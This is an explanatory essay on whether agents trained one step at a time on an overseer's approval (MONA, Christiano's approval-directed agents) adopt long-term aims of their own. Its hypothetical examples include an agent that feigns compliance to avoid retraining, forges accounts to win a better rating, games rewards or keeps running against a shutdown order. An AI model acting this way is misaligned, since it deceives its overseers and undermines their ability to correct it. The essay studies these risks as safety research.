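# Do agents trained one step at a time adopt the long-term aims of the overseer who judges them?

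## One-step training, long-range approval, and two readings of what the agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it a numerical reward. Ordinary training counts future rewards as well as the immediate one, so the program learns to plan, accepting a poor result now if a better one follows. Planning makes the method powerful, but it also worries people who work on AI safety, because a program can find a high-scoring plan that its designers would have rejected had they understood it. One proposed remedy is to train the program one step at a time, so that later events cannot reinforce an action, and to have an overseer (a person, a model or some procedure) reward each action for how useful it looks for the long run. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave this idea its main worked-out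 form in *MONA*, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

An agent trained one step at a time on an overseer's long-range approval may well act on long-term aims, but it is less clear whose aims they are. Perhaps the agent does what a far-sighted overseer would approve of, and stops when she would stop approving. Or perhaps it has adopted the long-term aim itself and will keep pursuing it even if she objects. We can't tell which is true while the overseer and agent agree.

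### Policy, reward, return and horizon

The basic vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. An agent interacts with its environment over a series of time steps. At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action, then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes it. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy.

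The *horizon* is how far ahead rewards still count. Designers usually set it with a discount rate, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a later reward once for every step of delay. The distant future weighs almost as much as the present when γ is close to 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and the textbook calls such an agent "myopic". A designer can also ignore all rewards after a set number of steps, but this fully removes their influence only when the horizon is a single step. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, with a longer horizon the rewards beyond the cutoff still shape how the agent acts at later steps, and those actions affect the rewards that do count.

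The size of a step therefore matters a lot. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending whenever a reward arrives or the environment gives a response that the policy could react to. One turn of dialogue is a step, and so is one request to a web server. In their coding experiment, a step could be up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) long, which leaves plenty of room for deliberation. They advise making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, and smaller, by a safe margin, than the agent would need to do unacceptable damage in one step.

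### Three objectives

Suppose an agent runs a shop for its owner. Restocking costs 2 today and brings in 10 tomorrow. Selling everything off brings in 5 today and nothing tomorrow. Doing nothing brings in nothing on either day.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest full-horizon return. In slightly simplified notation, where *s* is a state, *a* an action, *r* the reward and *T* the last step, the policy π should choose

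$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big)$$

In words, the rule is to take the action for which today's reward plus the expected rewards of all later steps is largest. With no discounting, restocking totals 8, selling off 5 and doing nothing 0, so the agent learns to restock. This happens because training credits today's action with tomorrow's reward of 10, and it works even if nobody understands why restocking leads to more reward.

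The one-step objective drops everything after the first term:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\, r(s_i,a)$$

Now restocking scores −2 and selling off scores 5, and the agent empties the shop.

MONA keeps the one-step form and adds a second number to the reward:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\big(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, the overseer's estimate, made at that step, of how much the action improves what comes after. If the owner expects restocking to bring in 10 and the other two actions to bring in nothing further, the totals are again 8, 5 and 0, and the agent restocks. But the 10 is now her forecast, and tomorrow's actual takings never enter the training signal, so if her forecast is wrong, the agent will make the same mistake.

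Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected value of the next state under the best possible policy, one-step training yields a policy that is optimal over the whole horizon. They offer this as an existence proof, since no real overseer estimates that well. They also show that when approval reflects the values of an imperfect expert, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert. Because of the optimality result, an agent trained over the full horizon and an agent trained one step at a time with very good approval can act identically at every step, so competent long-range behaviour is not enough to show that an agent has a long-range aim.

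### Where the foresight comes from

*MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah that accompanies the paper of the same name, distinguishes two ways a policy can acquire concern for the future. In *foresight through optimization*, the usual way, training passes later rewards back to earlier actions. In *foresight through reward*, the overseer scores an action higher when it looks useful for later. The MONA method blocks the first route and relies entirely on the second.

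They prefer this because the overseer then decides which kinds of foresight are rewarded. A strategy she can't follow gets no extra approval, so training doesn't push the agent towards it. The agent can still surprise her by working faster than she could, or by proposing something new and explaining it well, but it will probably miss excellent plans that baffle her. The paper's example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder, so an overseer scoring it in advance would have marked it down.

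Sutton and Barto's chapter in effect gives the opposite advice, that reward should specify what the agent is to achieve and never how. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture pieces and lose the game. Approval deliberately goes against this advice by including the overseer's idea of a sensible method in the reward. This makes sense where nobody trusts the final score enough to let an agent optimize it by any means available.

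To keep the two routes separate, the overseer may base approval on the agent's own explanation, a research team's work or months of forecasting, but not on what actually happened after the action. An owner who waits for tomorrow's takings before she scores today's restocking is passing later rewards back by hand. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to compute approval. At the safe end, the overseer predicts how she herself would carry on from the action. Next, she estimates how useful the action will be given that the agent carries on, which is the version they expect to be the right choice most often. At the far end, she lets the actions play out in the real world and scores the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Approval that uses a played-out result in place of a prediction can be called *outcome-based approval*. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a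 follow-up, treats this range as an open problem because the method's safety guarantees may weaken gradually as approval depends more on outcomes.

An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has such an incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the current state, reward and approval. The shop agent can still gain today by making restocking look better to the owner than it is, but not by arranging to get a generous score next week. The paper's experiments test whether this holds in training, using a gridworld agent that could block a camera and language models that wrote tests and judged loans. However, the theorem is about what the training signal rewards, and a policy can come to pursue something other than its reward.

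### Behaviour, reasoning and goals

Three different things about an agent can be far-sighted, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Behaviour is far-sighted if the actions serve long-term goals, however they are produced. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, allows a policy to be anything from a lookup table to an extensive search. A shop that follows a table with the entry "if shelves are half empty, restock" can do well in the long run, even though nothing in the table represents the future.

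Reasoning is far-sighted when the policy computes something about consequences beyond the current step. The same chapter defines planning similarly, as choosing a course of action by considering possible future situations. An agent might reason this way for a short-term purpose, such as forecasting next month's sales only to guess the score the owner is about to give.

A policy's goal is far-sighted if the policy chooses actions to bring about a later outcome, even when those actions earn less approval now.

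The dispute about MONA is mostly over what goals the training produces, and there are two readings. On the first, *inherited foresight*, the policy acts with the long run in view only because the overseer approves of doing so, and only as far as she does. On the second, a *long-horizon goal*, the policy pursues a later outcome for its own sake. Each case that follows requires choosing between these readings or admitting that the evidence does not allow a choice.

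The argument for inherited foresight is that training rewards only the approved step, so a long-horizon goal earns nothing extra. That is true, but the argument is weakened because the goal may not reduce the reward either. As long as the owner wants a profitable shop, an agent that aims at profit and an agent that aims at approval both restock and both earn 8. The training signal cannot distinguish them, so which one emerges must depend on something else, such as which is easier to learn or what the model was like before training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in their blog post that an agent's goals need not match its reward, and that an agent might reason about its own situation and choose a step that commits its later selves to its own goals. They do not think this will necessarily happen, but they call it a reasonable concern and attribute it largely to Richard Ngo, who argued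 against myopic training in 2020.

### The shop closes

We can tell the readings apart by creating a case where approval and the old aim favor different actions. Suppose the owner includes the day's takings in her approval, so that the agent receives a single score per step, which is 8 for restocking, 5 for selling everything and 0 for doing nothing. Three different policies would then score equally well. One restocks out of habit, another predicts which action the owner will approve and takes it, and the third pursues the shop's long-run profit.

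Then the owner decides to retire and close the shop, and the agent learns of it. Selling everything now earns 8, restocking earns 2, and a new option, extending the lease, earns 1.

| Policy | During training | After the owner decides to close | Approval it then earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | restocks | restocks | 2 |
| Predictor of approval | restocks | sells everything | 8 |
| Pursuer of long-run profit | restocks | extends the lease | 1 |

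The predictor is the clearest case of inherited foresight. It planned for the shop's future only as long as the owner cared about that future. The profit pursuer adopted the aim she had during training and kept it after she dropped it. So the test is whether the policy follows the overseer when she changes her mind, even when that works against the old aim.

An agent acting from habit would also fail to follow the owner, even though it has no goal, so failure to adapt is only weak evidence for a long-horizon goal. Further training on the new scores would presumably remove the habit. Extending the lease is much stronger evidence, because training never rewarded that action and only the old aim gives a reason for it. The agent also has to know about the change. If nobody tells the predictor that the shop is closing, it will keep restocking and look just like the others.

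A pass can also be misleading. A profit-seeking agent might sell everything and wait for a better chance if it expects the owner to retrain any agent that resists her. An observer therefore learns more from defiance in such a test than from compliance.

### Two assumptions

The example isolates the effect of one-step training only if two things hold.

One assumption is that the policy had no long-horizon goal before the training began. We can't take this for granted with language models, which go through a great deal of other training before reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues say that a model into which developers have instilled a "character" may pursue reward hacks (high-scoring behaviour its designers do not want) that its reinforcement learning does not encourage. If the shop agent cared about profit from the start, its extending the lease would not be evidence about MONA.

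The other is that nobody picks among finished agents by their long-run results. A developer who trains twenty shop agents on approval alone, then keeps the one whose shop made the most money over the year, is still selecting for long-run results. The textbook's opening chapter describes evolutionary methods, which select this way. They run many fixed policies for a long time and carry the ones that earn the most reward over to the next generation.

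Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed the effect in a very small experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step, so steady cooperation earns 0 per step and steady defection earns −½. An agent trained with γ at 0 ought to defect, and under a standard learning rule (REINFORCE, which makes rewarded actions more likely) it almost always did. The experimenters then trained a population of these agents side by side and, at intervals, overwrote the worst-scoring fifth with copies from the best-scoring fifth. Each agent's training was still fully short-sighted, but large populations often learned to cooperate with their future selves.

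Each policy in that experiment was one adjustable number, the probability of defecting, and the agent observed nothing. Such a policy could behave far-sightedly, but it could not reason about the future or have goals. The experiment therefore cannot show what the same selection would favour in a large network, which could have goals. Rotating the agents among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier moves, brought cooperation back down to nearly the baseline in most settings, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

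Another result is harder to attribute to selection. Krueger and colleagues also ran Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, with the discount rate γ at 0 and no population. In three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it mostly repeated its last move, it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation (0 points) and defection follow defection (−½), so its estimates for the two actions were nearly equal. Setting γ to 0 therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, and anyone who relies on one-step training has to check how the learner behaves.

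## Christiano's approval-directed agent and the overseer it carries inside

The shop agent that predicts its owner's approval is a small version of an older proposal. In *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano (2014) described a program, Arthur, that would choose all its actions this way, as an alternative to machines that pursue goals of their own. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating its human overseer, Hugh, would give if he thought it over at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

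Arthur differs slightly from a MONA agent. MONA is a training method, and its designers can't be sure in advance what the trained policy will compute, whereas Christiano stipulates that Arthur looks for whatever Hugh would approve. That should make Arthur the purest case of inherited foresight, but problems arise when Arthur has to be good at its job.

### Why Hugh would want an Arthur

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so its decisions can be no better than those the weaker of the two could make. When Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win, so Hugh might reasonably wonder why he shouldn't play himself.

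Christiano answers that the rating is hypothetical. For most actions, Arthur only predicts what Hugh would say, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs and still have free time. The predicted Hugh can spend hours on a choice that Arthur must make in a moment, and he can have powerful computers and a staff of assistants. He can also rate very small choices. In chess, if he rates which line to explore next as well as the final move, billions of approved choices may add up to play far better than his own. Arthur can advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer for the next, more capable Arthur.

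Christiano also lets the imagined Hugh judge with hindsight, which can conflict with MONA. There is no conflict if Arthur only guesses in advance what a better-informed Hugh would say. But in one version of the proposal, Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh may enter after the action. If Hugh has seen the results by then, his ratings are outcome-based approval, and later events affect the training signal again.

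Apart from that leak, long-term consequences influence Arthur only through Hugh's ratings. Hugh is supposed to rate an action higher when he expects better results from it, and how he assigns the ratings matters a good deal. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives.

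Christiano suggests two fixes, and would probably use both. Hugh can judge the choice by what Arthur knew, rating crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Or his ratings can reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose he rates waiting 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, and rates crossing 1 if the bridge holds and 0 if it collapses. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but Arthur now waits, entirely because of the ratings it expects from Hugh.

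Rating actions this way requires much less of Hugh than rating whole futures, which would take far more wisdom than anyone has now. In a follow-up, Christiano imagined an AI system choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the system's evidence, without knowing where it actually is.

Mistakes in the setup should also do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Christiano expects Arthur to be listless, whereas a program given a slightly wrong goal might pursue it hard and hide the problem.

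Arthur's basic drawback is limited foresight. Christiano later grouped the approval-directed agent with two other designs, one that does what its user would tell it to do and one that does what its user would prefer, and called them all *act-based agents*. He acknowledged that they have only as much foresight as the user. He thought this was also, in a sense, why they are robust, because they don't take actions if nobody can see the point of them. For such a system to act wisely, its user has to be wise and roughly its intellectual peer. Christiano thought this was realistic, since the user can get help from other act-based agents and can spend days checking what a machine decided in seconds.

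One of Christiano's examples closely resembles the shop that closes. A user firmly instructs an agent to turn itself off, but the agent believes it could serve the user better by staying on. An approval-directed agent shuts down anyway if the user would rate shutting down highest. Arthur, the agent, also remains approval-directed only as long as Hugh, its overseer, would disapprove of its becoming something else.

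### Predicting a planner

All this assumes that Arthur can tell what Hugh would say. In familiar situations, a few rules of thumb may be enough, such as "Hugh dislikes losing control of things." These rules don't cover new situations. If Hugh thinks ahead to rate actions, Arthur may have to think ahead as Hugh would. Arthur would then contain a planner, even though the program was meant to replace planners.

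Christiano anticipated that Arthur might perform a calculation because it will help predict Hugh's rating, which would give Arthur an internal goal of accurate prediction. He proposed making the inner steps approval-directed too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it. This would also make Arthur less likely to exploit Hugh's mistakes. Hugh will overrate some actions because he doesn't understand them, and a program that maximizes his ratings may seek those out. If every inner step needed Hugh's approval, Arthur wouldn't search for such actions, because Hugh wouldn't approve of the search.

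Approval can't guide everything Arthur does. To work out what Hugh thinks, Arthur has to move data around inside a computer, and it can't first ask whether he approves of each move. At some level it follows its code or a learned habit, as a goal-directed program does. Christiano accepted this, and said that whether anyone can build an intelligent Arthur without goal-directed parts was probably the most important question to follow up. Others have been more sceptical. *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice's wiki page of collected objections, quotes a critic who argues that Arthur is still picking whatever scores highest. If the defence is that Hugh would disapprove of single-minded maximizing, the critic asks what mathematics Arthur will use instead.

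The same problem came up in a forum discussion about imitation learning, which trains a program to copy someone's behaviour. Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, had given imitation as an example of a way to get a capable agent that isn't goal-directed. A commenter objected that if the person has goals, a copy that keeps working in situations nobody has demonstrated must do much the same planning as the person, because it would have no other way to work out what they would do there. The commenter added that a copy that works only where it has seen examples is more like a tool than an agent.

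Shah replied with an example in which his assistant pursues X because he does, and switches to Y when he does. He argued that the assistant had been aiming at whatever Shah's goal happened to be, and never really at X.

The commenter asked what would cause the switch. If "the assistant" means the network as it was when training ended, it will probably keep pursuing X, unless it also learned to imitate the way Shah changes his mind. If training continues, new demonstrations can move it to Y. Shah said he had meant continued training, and he accepted the rest of the analysis.

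I think the commenter was right about this, and it matters for any agent that people train on approval and then leave alone. The shop owner may have trained an agent that follows her wishes, but only in the sense that she kept correcting it. Once she stops, it will follow a change of mind only if training taught it to treat her wishes as changeable. An agent that worked for many owners with different plans would have had to learn this, while an agent that worked for one owner who always wanted profit would not have needed to.

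An agent can work out someone's plans without sharing her aims. A chess player works out her opponent's best plan in order to stop it. Arthur is a harder case because it does what the plan recommends, so as long as Hugh's aims stay the same, its actions look just like those of a program that has those aims itself. The difference is how Hugh's aims enter the calculation. If Arthur treats them as a fact about Hugh, it revises them when it learns something new about him. If they have become the fixed standard by which Arthur picks its actions, the new information changes nothing, and Arthur has the aims itself.

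It also matters whose position the program plans from. Another participant in the discussion asked whether a network that mimics Hitler would be just as likely to try to take over the world. It might well be, because a copy does what the original would do in its place, including getting power for itself. Arthur instead works out what Hugh would want *Arthur* to do. A power-hungry Hugh would approve of Arthur getting power for Hugh, which would still be bad, but he has no reason to approve of Arthur keeping any.

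Shah also argued that an imitator that is unsure what the person would do, and can find out, doesn't need to adopt a planner's usual subgoals, such as staying switched on. If it found a new resource, it would take it only if it was confident that she would, and otherwise it would watch her or ask. But he conceded that imitation learning at the time didn't provide this caution. A copy trained that way might take the resource, leave it alone or burn it, depending on how it extrapolated.

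Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the extrapolation could go badly wrong. As Christiano reported it, a program that predicts a human might conclude that she approves of whatever maximizes expected utility, but get her utility function slightly wrong. It might then do something irreversible, such as killing its users, because that scores best on the values it has wrongly attributed to them. Christiano thought a person would find this prediction comically bad, and that a learner needs only the vaguest understanding of people to know that they don't approve of being killed.

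I find his reply convincing for crude cases and less so for subtle ones. Ryan Carey pointed out that it works best for actions people normally take. A program that searches hard for the action with the highest predicted approval is likely to choose an unusual one, for which nobody has checked the prediction. That is a reason to worry more about Arthur than about a plain imitator, which only has to guess the most likely action and doesn't need to consider strange ones.

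It is easier to describe Arthur's procedure than to train a program to follow it. In 2014 Christiano doubted that a blind search over possible agents, keeping those with the best approval scores, could produce an agent that follows it. He argued that agents that maximize approval in the test cases need not do so elsewhere, just as evolution selected people for reproducing but produced people who often want other things. He later withdrew the conclusion, saying he now felt that powerful search or gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting a neural network in small steps) could probably produce approval-directed agents. His original worry still applies to MONA, which can reward approved actions but can't write Arthur's procedure into the network.

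### The overseer now and the overseer later

Even a perfect predictor of approval could be dangerous, depending on when the approval it predicts occurs. Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, approached this problem through wireheading, in which an agent gets a high score by tampering with whatever produces the score.

He distinguishes an easy and a hard problem. In the easy one, software calculates the agent's reward. An agent that predicts the software's output and tries to increase it will, if it is clever enough, rewrite the software. The solution is to have the agent evaluate its plans with the current software. A plan to rewrite the software then scores poorly, because the current version gives no reward for being rewritten.

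In the hard problem, the agent has to satisfy a person, and people can be manipulated just as software can. Demski sees approval-directed agents as a way around this, since they replace the software with the person's judgment of each action. The overseer judges the plan as she is now, before it can influence her.

Suppose the shop agent could show its owner forged accounts. Once she believes them she'd rate the agent's conduct 9. Today, if she knew of the plan to forge them, she'd rate it 0, and she'd rate honest restocking 8. An agent that seeks her future verdict chooses a plan *p* by

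$$\arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{after }p}(p)\big]$$

where R is her rating and the subscript gives the state she is in when she makes it. This agent forges the accounts, because 9 beats 8. An agent that judges by the owner as she is now uses

$$\arg\max_p\ R_{\text{now}}(p)$$

and it restocks. Both agents model the same woman, and both may look months ahead. Only the forger gains by changing her.

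MONA gets part of this result in a different way, since its training doesn't reward an agent for winning the owner over to get a better rating next week. The agent can still manipulate today's rating, though, and Arthur has a similar weakness. A reader of Christiano's post imagined a simulated Hugh in a box, with a dial for his approval, who hears a description of every possible action. A thorough enough search will find a description that brainwashes him. Someone replied that such an action would do its harm when it is described to Hugh, not when Arthur carries it out, and that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions. This is reassuring only as long as Hugh stays smarter than that process.

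### Alex and the imagined Hugh

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, argues that people already act as approval-directed agents some of the time, and he looks for an example in human pride. IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's family of methods for building approval-directed agents through repeated rounds of training. Byrnes doesn't believe in IDA, but he thinks the idea of an approval-directed agent may still be sound.

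Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who takes pride in being honest. He claims that this pride traces back to someone Alex greatly admires who thinks honesty is good, and he borrows the name Hugh for this person. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and might think of getting it by tricking Hugh into believing he is honest. The trick would impress the real Hugh later, but the Hugh Alex imagines is appalled as soon as Alex thinks of it, so the plan feels bad and Alex drops it. The imagined Hugh's reaction is part of how Alex evaluates his plans, and this protects the real Hugh from manipulation. Byrnes attributes the feeling to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. He adds that other considerations can outweigh this drive.

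A commenter suspected that Alex's honesty is a stand-in for long-term cooperation, because Hugh would turn against him if he found out about the trick. That is surely true of some Alexes. But Byrnes says some people stick to their self-image even when they're confident that nobody will ever know, and some do so even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. He thinks this kind of motive grows out of a lifetime of other people's approval, but insists that it is quite different from planning to get more approval in the future. Prudence could explain how people came to have such a drive, but not Alex's motive when he stays honest to his own disadvantage and expects nothing in return.

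This is thin evidence about AI. Byrnes takes it to show that the arrangement is compatible with powerful general intelligence, and one human example is enough for that. He does not claim to know how to build it, and he says he doesn't know whether there is a route from here to safe AI.

He names two obstacles, both taken from Demski. The imagined overseer has to be a learned substitute, because no real person could inspect every plan. One human considers several plans a second, or millions a year. A useful AI system would need billions or trillions of evaluations, and the plans would be written in terms that people can't read. What happens when the substitute and the real overseer judge a plan differently?

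Demski gives a reason to expect that they will. If you teach a system what counts as building a bridge from examples that people have labelled, the rule "whatever people labelled as a bridge in these examples" will always fit at least as well as the rule you meant, and more examples of the same kind can't separate the two. I expect the same problem with approval, since a model of Hugh learned from his recorded ratings may be a model of the record rather than of Hugh. Demski suggests asking people to judge made-up cases, including imaginary worlds where nobody is judging. But for that to work, the system would have to explain its own ideas in terms people understand.

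The other obstacle is that a simulated overseer inside the agent's thinking knows only what the real overseer knows. Byrnes imagines an AI system working on futuristic nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The real overseer has no idea what that means, so the simulated one can't say whether it's a good plan. A commenter suggested a partial remedy: reward the system for explanations that the simulated overseer can follow. The system didn't start with the concept, so it must have built it from others that may be easier to grasp. If it can't find an explanation, the simulated overseer should reject the plan. I suspect this would work better in fields where somebody can check the explanation than in long-range strategy.

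Another commenter raised what I think is the most serious difficulty for Alex, which is that no feedback corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good. Hugh can tell Arthur that it has misjudged him, but Byrnes's examples of idols include Jesus and a cartoon character, who won't tell Alex that he has misjudged them. Byrnes says that what matters is what Alex *believes* his idol values. The idol might not even be human. A commenter wondered what would happen if a group of AI systems came to want the group's approval instead of people's, and its values then drifted.

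So Arthur and Alex belong under different readings, although both have an overseer inside. Arthur's overseer is an estimate of a real person, Hugh. When Arthur hears that Hugh has changed his mind, the estimate changes and so does Arthur's behaviour, which makes this a case of inherited foresight. Alex has a lasting aim that began as someone's approval and no longer needs it. He would give up the approval of everyone around him to keep that aim, which rules out inherited foresight, at least from them. Byrnes doesn't say whether news that the real Hugh had stopped caring about honesty would weaken Alex's pride or only make Alex stop admiring Hugh.

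Whether Alex has a long-horizon goal depends on what his imagined overseer values. His overseer values honesty, which Alex can practice in each act without wanting any particular future. But suppose a shop agent had formed the same kind of attachment to an owner who cared most about keeping the shop open. When the real owner decides to retire, the agent's imagined owner still wants the shop open, so the agent extends the lease.

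## The berry collector and the book writer: Ngo's argument that approving steps rewards plans

A shop agent that extends the lease for the sake of an imagined owner has an unusual history, but Richard Ngo thought one-step training could go wrong without one. In *Arguments against myopic training*, a 2020 forum post, he argued that an overseer who approves of an action because of where she expects it to lead is already rewarding the plan. If he is right, rewarding the agent one step at a time makes little difference.

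Ngo also thought the method demanded more of the overseer. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the overseer can give it a reward of 0, then reward or penalize the agent once the reply shows how good the email was. Training then assigns credit or blame for that result to the email. In one-step training, she has to judge the email before the reply arrives. She must foresee whatever would make it work, so Ngo expected that she would have to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. AlphaGo's designers needed only a rule for who had won. He guessed that if they had needed to understand the advantages of each move beforehand, the program would have arrived years or decades later.

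A large gain in safety might justify that drawback, but Ngo couldn't find one. His main reason is a mathematical result that holds even for a task as simple as collecting berries.

### Three steps in a berry patch

Suppose an agent has three steps to gather berries, and a berry gathered later is worth as much as one gathered now. Picking by hand brings in 1 berry per step. Building a basket takes one step and brings in no berries, but each later step of picking brings in 3.

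If the agent picks first, it does best to build at the second step and pick 3 berries at the third, for a total of 4. If it builds first, it can pick 3 berries at each of the next two steps, for a total of 6. In reinforcement learning, these totals are the optimal values, written Q\*, of picking and building at the first step. An action's optimal value is the return from taking that action now and acting as well as possible from then on.

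An agent trained over the full horizon on berries learns to build the basket, because building first yields 6 berries and picking first yields 4. Suppose instead that an overseer who knows the patch perfectly scores each action with its optimal value and trains the agent on that step's score alone. The agent receives 4 for picking and 6 for building, so it also learns to build the basket, even though the berries it collects later don't affect how training treats the first choice.

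Ngo concluded from this that if working out where berries come from helps the full-horizon agent, it also helps the one-step agent, because that is how it can tell which action will score 6. One-step training therefore doesn't protect against far-sighted reasoning, and may well encourage it.

He then showed that the equivalence runs the other way too. Write M(s,a) for the overseer's whole score for action *a* in state *s*, which MONA splits into immediate reward and approval. Let *s′* be the state that follows. Ngo's formula turns any such score into an ordinary reward:

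$$R(s,a)=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

In the berry patch, γ is 1. After picking by hand, the best score available at the second step is 3 (build, then pick 3), so the formula gives picking a reward of 4 − 3 = 1. After building, the best score is 6, so building gets 6 − 6 = 0. These rewards equal the number of berries each action brings in at that step.

The formula works because moving its last term to the other side gives

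$$M(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

which is the Bellman optimality equation, the condition that defines the optimal values for a reward R. Whatever scores an overseer hands out, there is some reward for which those scores are the correct long-run values, and an agent that perfectly maximizes that reward over the whole horizon will do just what the one-step agent does. Ngo admitted that the formula is hard to apply when there are too many actions to check, but he expected people to come very close in practice.

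One commenter objected that the argument would also apply to an overseer who gives each action a random score and never changes it. The formula turns those scores into a reward as well, so an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action also perfectly maximizes some long-run reward. Nobody would conclude that this agent is likely to start grabbing resources. The commenter pointed out that most reward functions have optimal policies that seek power, and that every policy is optimal for some reward function, but that most policies don't seek power.

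This is a good objection to using the formula alone, because the formula shows only which actions score highest, not what the agent is aiming for or whether it has aims at all. To reach a worrying conclusion, Ngo has to add a claim about how a real overseer would arrive at her scores. He claims that a useful overseer predicts what actions will lead to.

### What an expert's approval can teach

Farquhar and colleagues make the same connection in their two optimality theorems about MONA, though they present it as an advantage. In the berry patch, ideal approval (the value of the next state under the best possible policy) is 3 after picking and 6 after building. With the immediate berries added, the scores are again 4 and 6, and an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action meets the Bellman condition in every state.

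The other theorem replaces the perfect overseer with an expert who may be far from perfect. Approval is now the return that the expert would earn if she took over after the agent's action. Suppose she has never made a basket and always picks by hand, which gets her 3 berries, but would use a basket if somebody gave her one. She scores picking at 1 + 2 = 3, because she would pick by hand twice more. She scores building at 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. So the agent learns to build a basket and gathers 6 berries, while a perfect imitator of the expert would gather 3.

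The textbook's policy improvement theorem guarantees that the agent never does worse than its expert. The theorem covers any policy that picks the best action at each state, assuming the old policy (here, the expert) will take over afterwards.

The improvement has a limit. If the episode lasts four steps and a basket takes two, one for the frame and one for the weaving, making the basket first brings in 0 + 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 berries, while picking by hand brings in 4. But if the overseer never weaves, she would put a finished frame aside and pick by hand for the remaining three steps. She scores making the frame at 3 and picking at 4, so the agent never starts on the basket and she loses two berries. She is also protected, because the agent likewise never starts a two-step reward hack that she wouldn't complete herself.

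Nobody knows how far past an expert this kind of training could take an agent on a hard task. In a June 2025 interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, suggested training a Go program with approval based on a good amateur's position estimates, then seeing how much stronger than the amateur it becomes. Lindner liked the idea and thought the method might reach well beyond human strength, because people can judge a move much better than they can come up with one.

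Filan also thought move 37 was a poor example of something approval would miss. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move when he came back to the board, and the commentators seemed to understand it fairly well once they had seen it. Filan thought some openings that Go programs have discovered were better examples, though even those often make sense to a person who looks ten moves ahead.

### When the overseer is wrong

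Both theorems assume that approval correctly measures somebody's long-run returns. Suppose the agent can also spread a fertilizer at its first step. The overseer expects this to yield 7 berries in total, but the fertilizer is poisonous. It yields none and ruins 10 berries she has already stored.

| First action | True long-run total | Overseer's score | Reward from Ngo's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
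| Pick by hand | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Build a basket | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Spread fertilizer | −10 | 7 | 17 |

The agent trained on her scores spreads the fertilizer. A full-horizon agent rewarded for actual berries would learn not to, because the loss happens within the episode and training would penalize the earlier step that caused it. As in the email example, an overseer who ignores a trustworthy final count gives up information she could have used.

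The 17 in the table assumes that the damage appears at the second step, when the overseer sees it and scores even the best remaining action at −10. The formula then gives 7 − (−10) = 17 for spreading the fertilizer. A full-horizon agent trained on the converted rewards gets 17 and then −10, for a total of 7, so it also poisons the patch. The conversion reproduces the overseer's mistake only by adding a large bonus for it. Ngo regarded this kind of conversion as trivial. He was interested in a version where the overseer later notices that her earlier evaluation was poor and gives further rewards to correct it, which one-step training doesn't allow.

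The objective that a policy trained this way serves depends on the approval it receives. If approval is ideal, the policy maximizes berries. If approval comes from an expert, the policy gathers berries by methods that she can see are valuable, given what she would do next. If her forecast of the berries is mistaken, the policy takes the steps her forecast favors, even when that yields fewer of the berries she wanted.

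The fertilizer also distinguishes the two readings of the trained agent. An agent that wants berries for their own sake and knows more chemistry than its overseer would build the basket instead of spreading the fertilizer, giving up 1 point for the sake of a later outcome. This agent has a long-horizon goal, and it does what the overseer would want if she knew what it knows. An agent that predicts her approval would spread the poisonous fertilizer and score 7 points.

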